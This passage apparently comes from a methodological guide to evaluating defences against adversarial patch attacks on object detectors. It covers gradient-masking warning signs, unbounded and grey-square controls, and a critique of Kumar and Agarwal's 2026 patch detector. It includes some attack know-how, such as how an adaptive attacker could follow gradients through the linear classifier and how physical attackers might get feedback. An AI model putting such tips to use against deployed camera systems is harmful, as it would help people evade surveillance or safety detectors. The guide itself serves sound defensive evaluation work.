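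- The number of steps, draws, restarts and weights, and the computing time, which show how hard the evaluator tried.

Evaluators should not treat the time or computation an attack needs as a measure of robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. They also consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps.

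### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient-based attack has failed for lack of useful gradients. The table applies them to patches.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A transfer or query-based attack does more damage than the white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same options and more information |
| One large step works better than many small ones | The longer attack has probably become stuck |
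| Random patches succeed where optimised ones fail | Optimisation should beat guessing |
| A larger patch does no more damage | The attacker has more pixels to work with |
| An unbounded attack does not succeed on every image | An attacker without limits can show the system anything |

When thermometer encoding's designers tested it, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but images made to fool a different model lowered it to 67%. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, so this result suggests that theirs was too weak. An evaluator making the same comparison with patch attacks has to keep the size, position and number of patches the same.

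If more steps do not improve an attack, it may be stuck or it may have found the best patch. Restarts help distinguish the two cases. If attacks from ten starting patches end with very different losses, most of them got stuck. If a patch from another attack does better than all ten, the white-box attack has not found the best patch.

### What "unbounded" means for a patch

For attacks that change the whole image slightly, "unbounded" means removing the limit on how much each pixel may change. A patch attacker can usually set pixels to any value already, so the equivalent is to enlarge the patch.

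At the extreme, the patch covers the entire image. The attacker could then hide a person by showing the system an ordinary photograph of an empty street, or make a person appear by showing it a photograph of someone. The defence has to treat both photographs as clean, so the attack should succeed on nearly every image, apart from false alarms and the detector's ordinary mistakes. If gradient descent still can't find a successful patch, the attack is faulty, because such a patch exists.

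Testing intermediate patch sizes can also reveal a weak attack. When a digital patch is made for a single image, the attacker can fill any extra area with the original pixels and get the same result, so the best possible success rate never falls as the area grows. If the measured rate falls, the attack did not find the best patch. The best possible rate can fall for universal patches, because one pattern cannot match the background in every photograph.

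Each patch size also needs a plain grey square as a control. If an optimised patch covering half of each person hides 30% of people and a grey square of the same size hides 50%, the optimisation has failed, because the attacker could have used the grey square. The 30% is then weak evidence of how well the defence works.

Passing all these checks does not prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences that mask gradients do not show them. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves noted that the signs might not cover every case.

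### A 2026 defence against this procedure

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, propose a defence in which a pretrained network extracts features from an image and a simple classifier uses them to label the image as clean or patched. They tested it on photographs from ImageNet and COCO with ten patches that other researchers had optimised against three older image classifiers.

When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination of network and classifier was about 99% accurate. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such figures can give a false sense of security, so they trained the defence on one patch at a time and tested it on the other nine. The best combination in this test, a vision transformer with a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, averaged only 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Its accuracy on COCO ranged from 73% to 86% depending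 on the training patch. Adding image noise that the defence had not seen in training lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points.

| Test | Did Kumar and Agarwal run it? |
|---|---|
| Patches missing from the training data | Yes, nine for each training patch |
| Image noise | Yes, three kinds |
| Limits on the attacker's knowledge and the patch's size | Not stated |
| Attack on the defence and the protected model together | No |
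| Gradient-free attack on the defence | No |
| Larger patches, or several at once | No |
| Printed patches | No, only digital ones |
| AP or attack success with the defence in place | No |

Kumar and Agarwal measured what the patches do to undefended object detectors, and the effect was small. The mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 36.88 to 33.62, and that of YOLOv8 from 36.69 to 33.41. With both patches and noise, the scores fell to 20.89 and 15.87. They attribute the larger drop to the combination, but noise alone might account for most of it, and they report no scores for noise alone.

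Accuracy also combines false alarms and missed patches. If half the test images are clean, an accuracy of 80% could mean that the defence misjudges 20% of the clean images and 20% of the patched ones, or that it never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of the patches. For a defence that only raises an alarm, the most useful figure would be the share of images in which the patch hides the object and no alarm sounds.

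The missing adaptive attack would be easy to run. With the default settings that Kumar and Agarwal used, the recommended classifier is linear, so it compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The vision transformer is differentiable too, so an attacker could add the sum to the loss and follow its gradient without BPDA or EOT. For the alternative classifiers built from decision trees, the attacker would need a differentiable substitute or a query-based attack.

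Kumar and Agarwal nevertheless advise defenders in real-world settings to choose the transformer with this classifier. Their results support only the narrower claim that it recognises many unfamiliar patches made without knowledge of it. By comparison, Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested their 2026 defence against three adaptive attacks, one of which limited the contrast that the defence detects. They also criticise NAPGuard's designers for publishing no adaptive test.

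### When a limited test may be enough

Many real attackers know less than this procedure assumes. Someone who wants to avoid a shop's camera may simply download a known patch and print it. Results on ready-made patches are relevant to an operator worried mainly about such people. Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a defence should shape its evaluation. A spam filter whose model spammers cannot access needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. They also point out that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

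Physical attackers also get poor feedback. PatchBandit needs the detector's confidence scores and may take over a thousand queries for a single image. A person in front of a shop's camera sees no scores and would attract attention long before making that many attempts. But they may be able to get better feedback by buying the same camera, or by running a published detector and defence at home.

The cost of an attack deters attackers only if it is high compared with what they stand to gain. If a suitable computer costs $2 an hour to rent, the 33 hours in the DIFFender example would cost less than $70. A universal patch would cost more to optimise, but its maker pays only once and anyone can then print it, so most users need neither the money nor the skill to make one.

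Worst-case tests can be useful even when an attack is unlikely. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it directly.

A designer with a small budget can still publish a limited test if the claim is equally limited, such as "Detects most of these ten patches, which were made without knowledge of the defence". Athalye and colleagues would let even a restricted attacker know the model's design and training method, and query the model.
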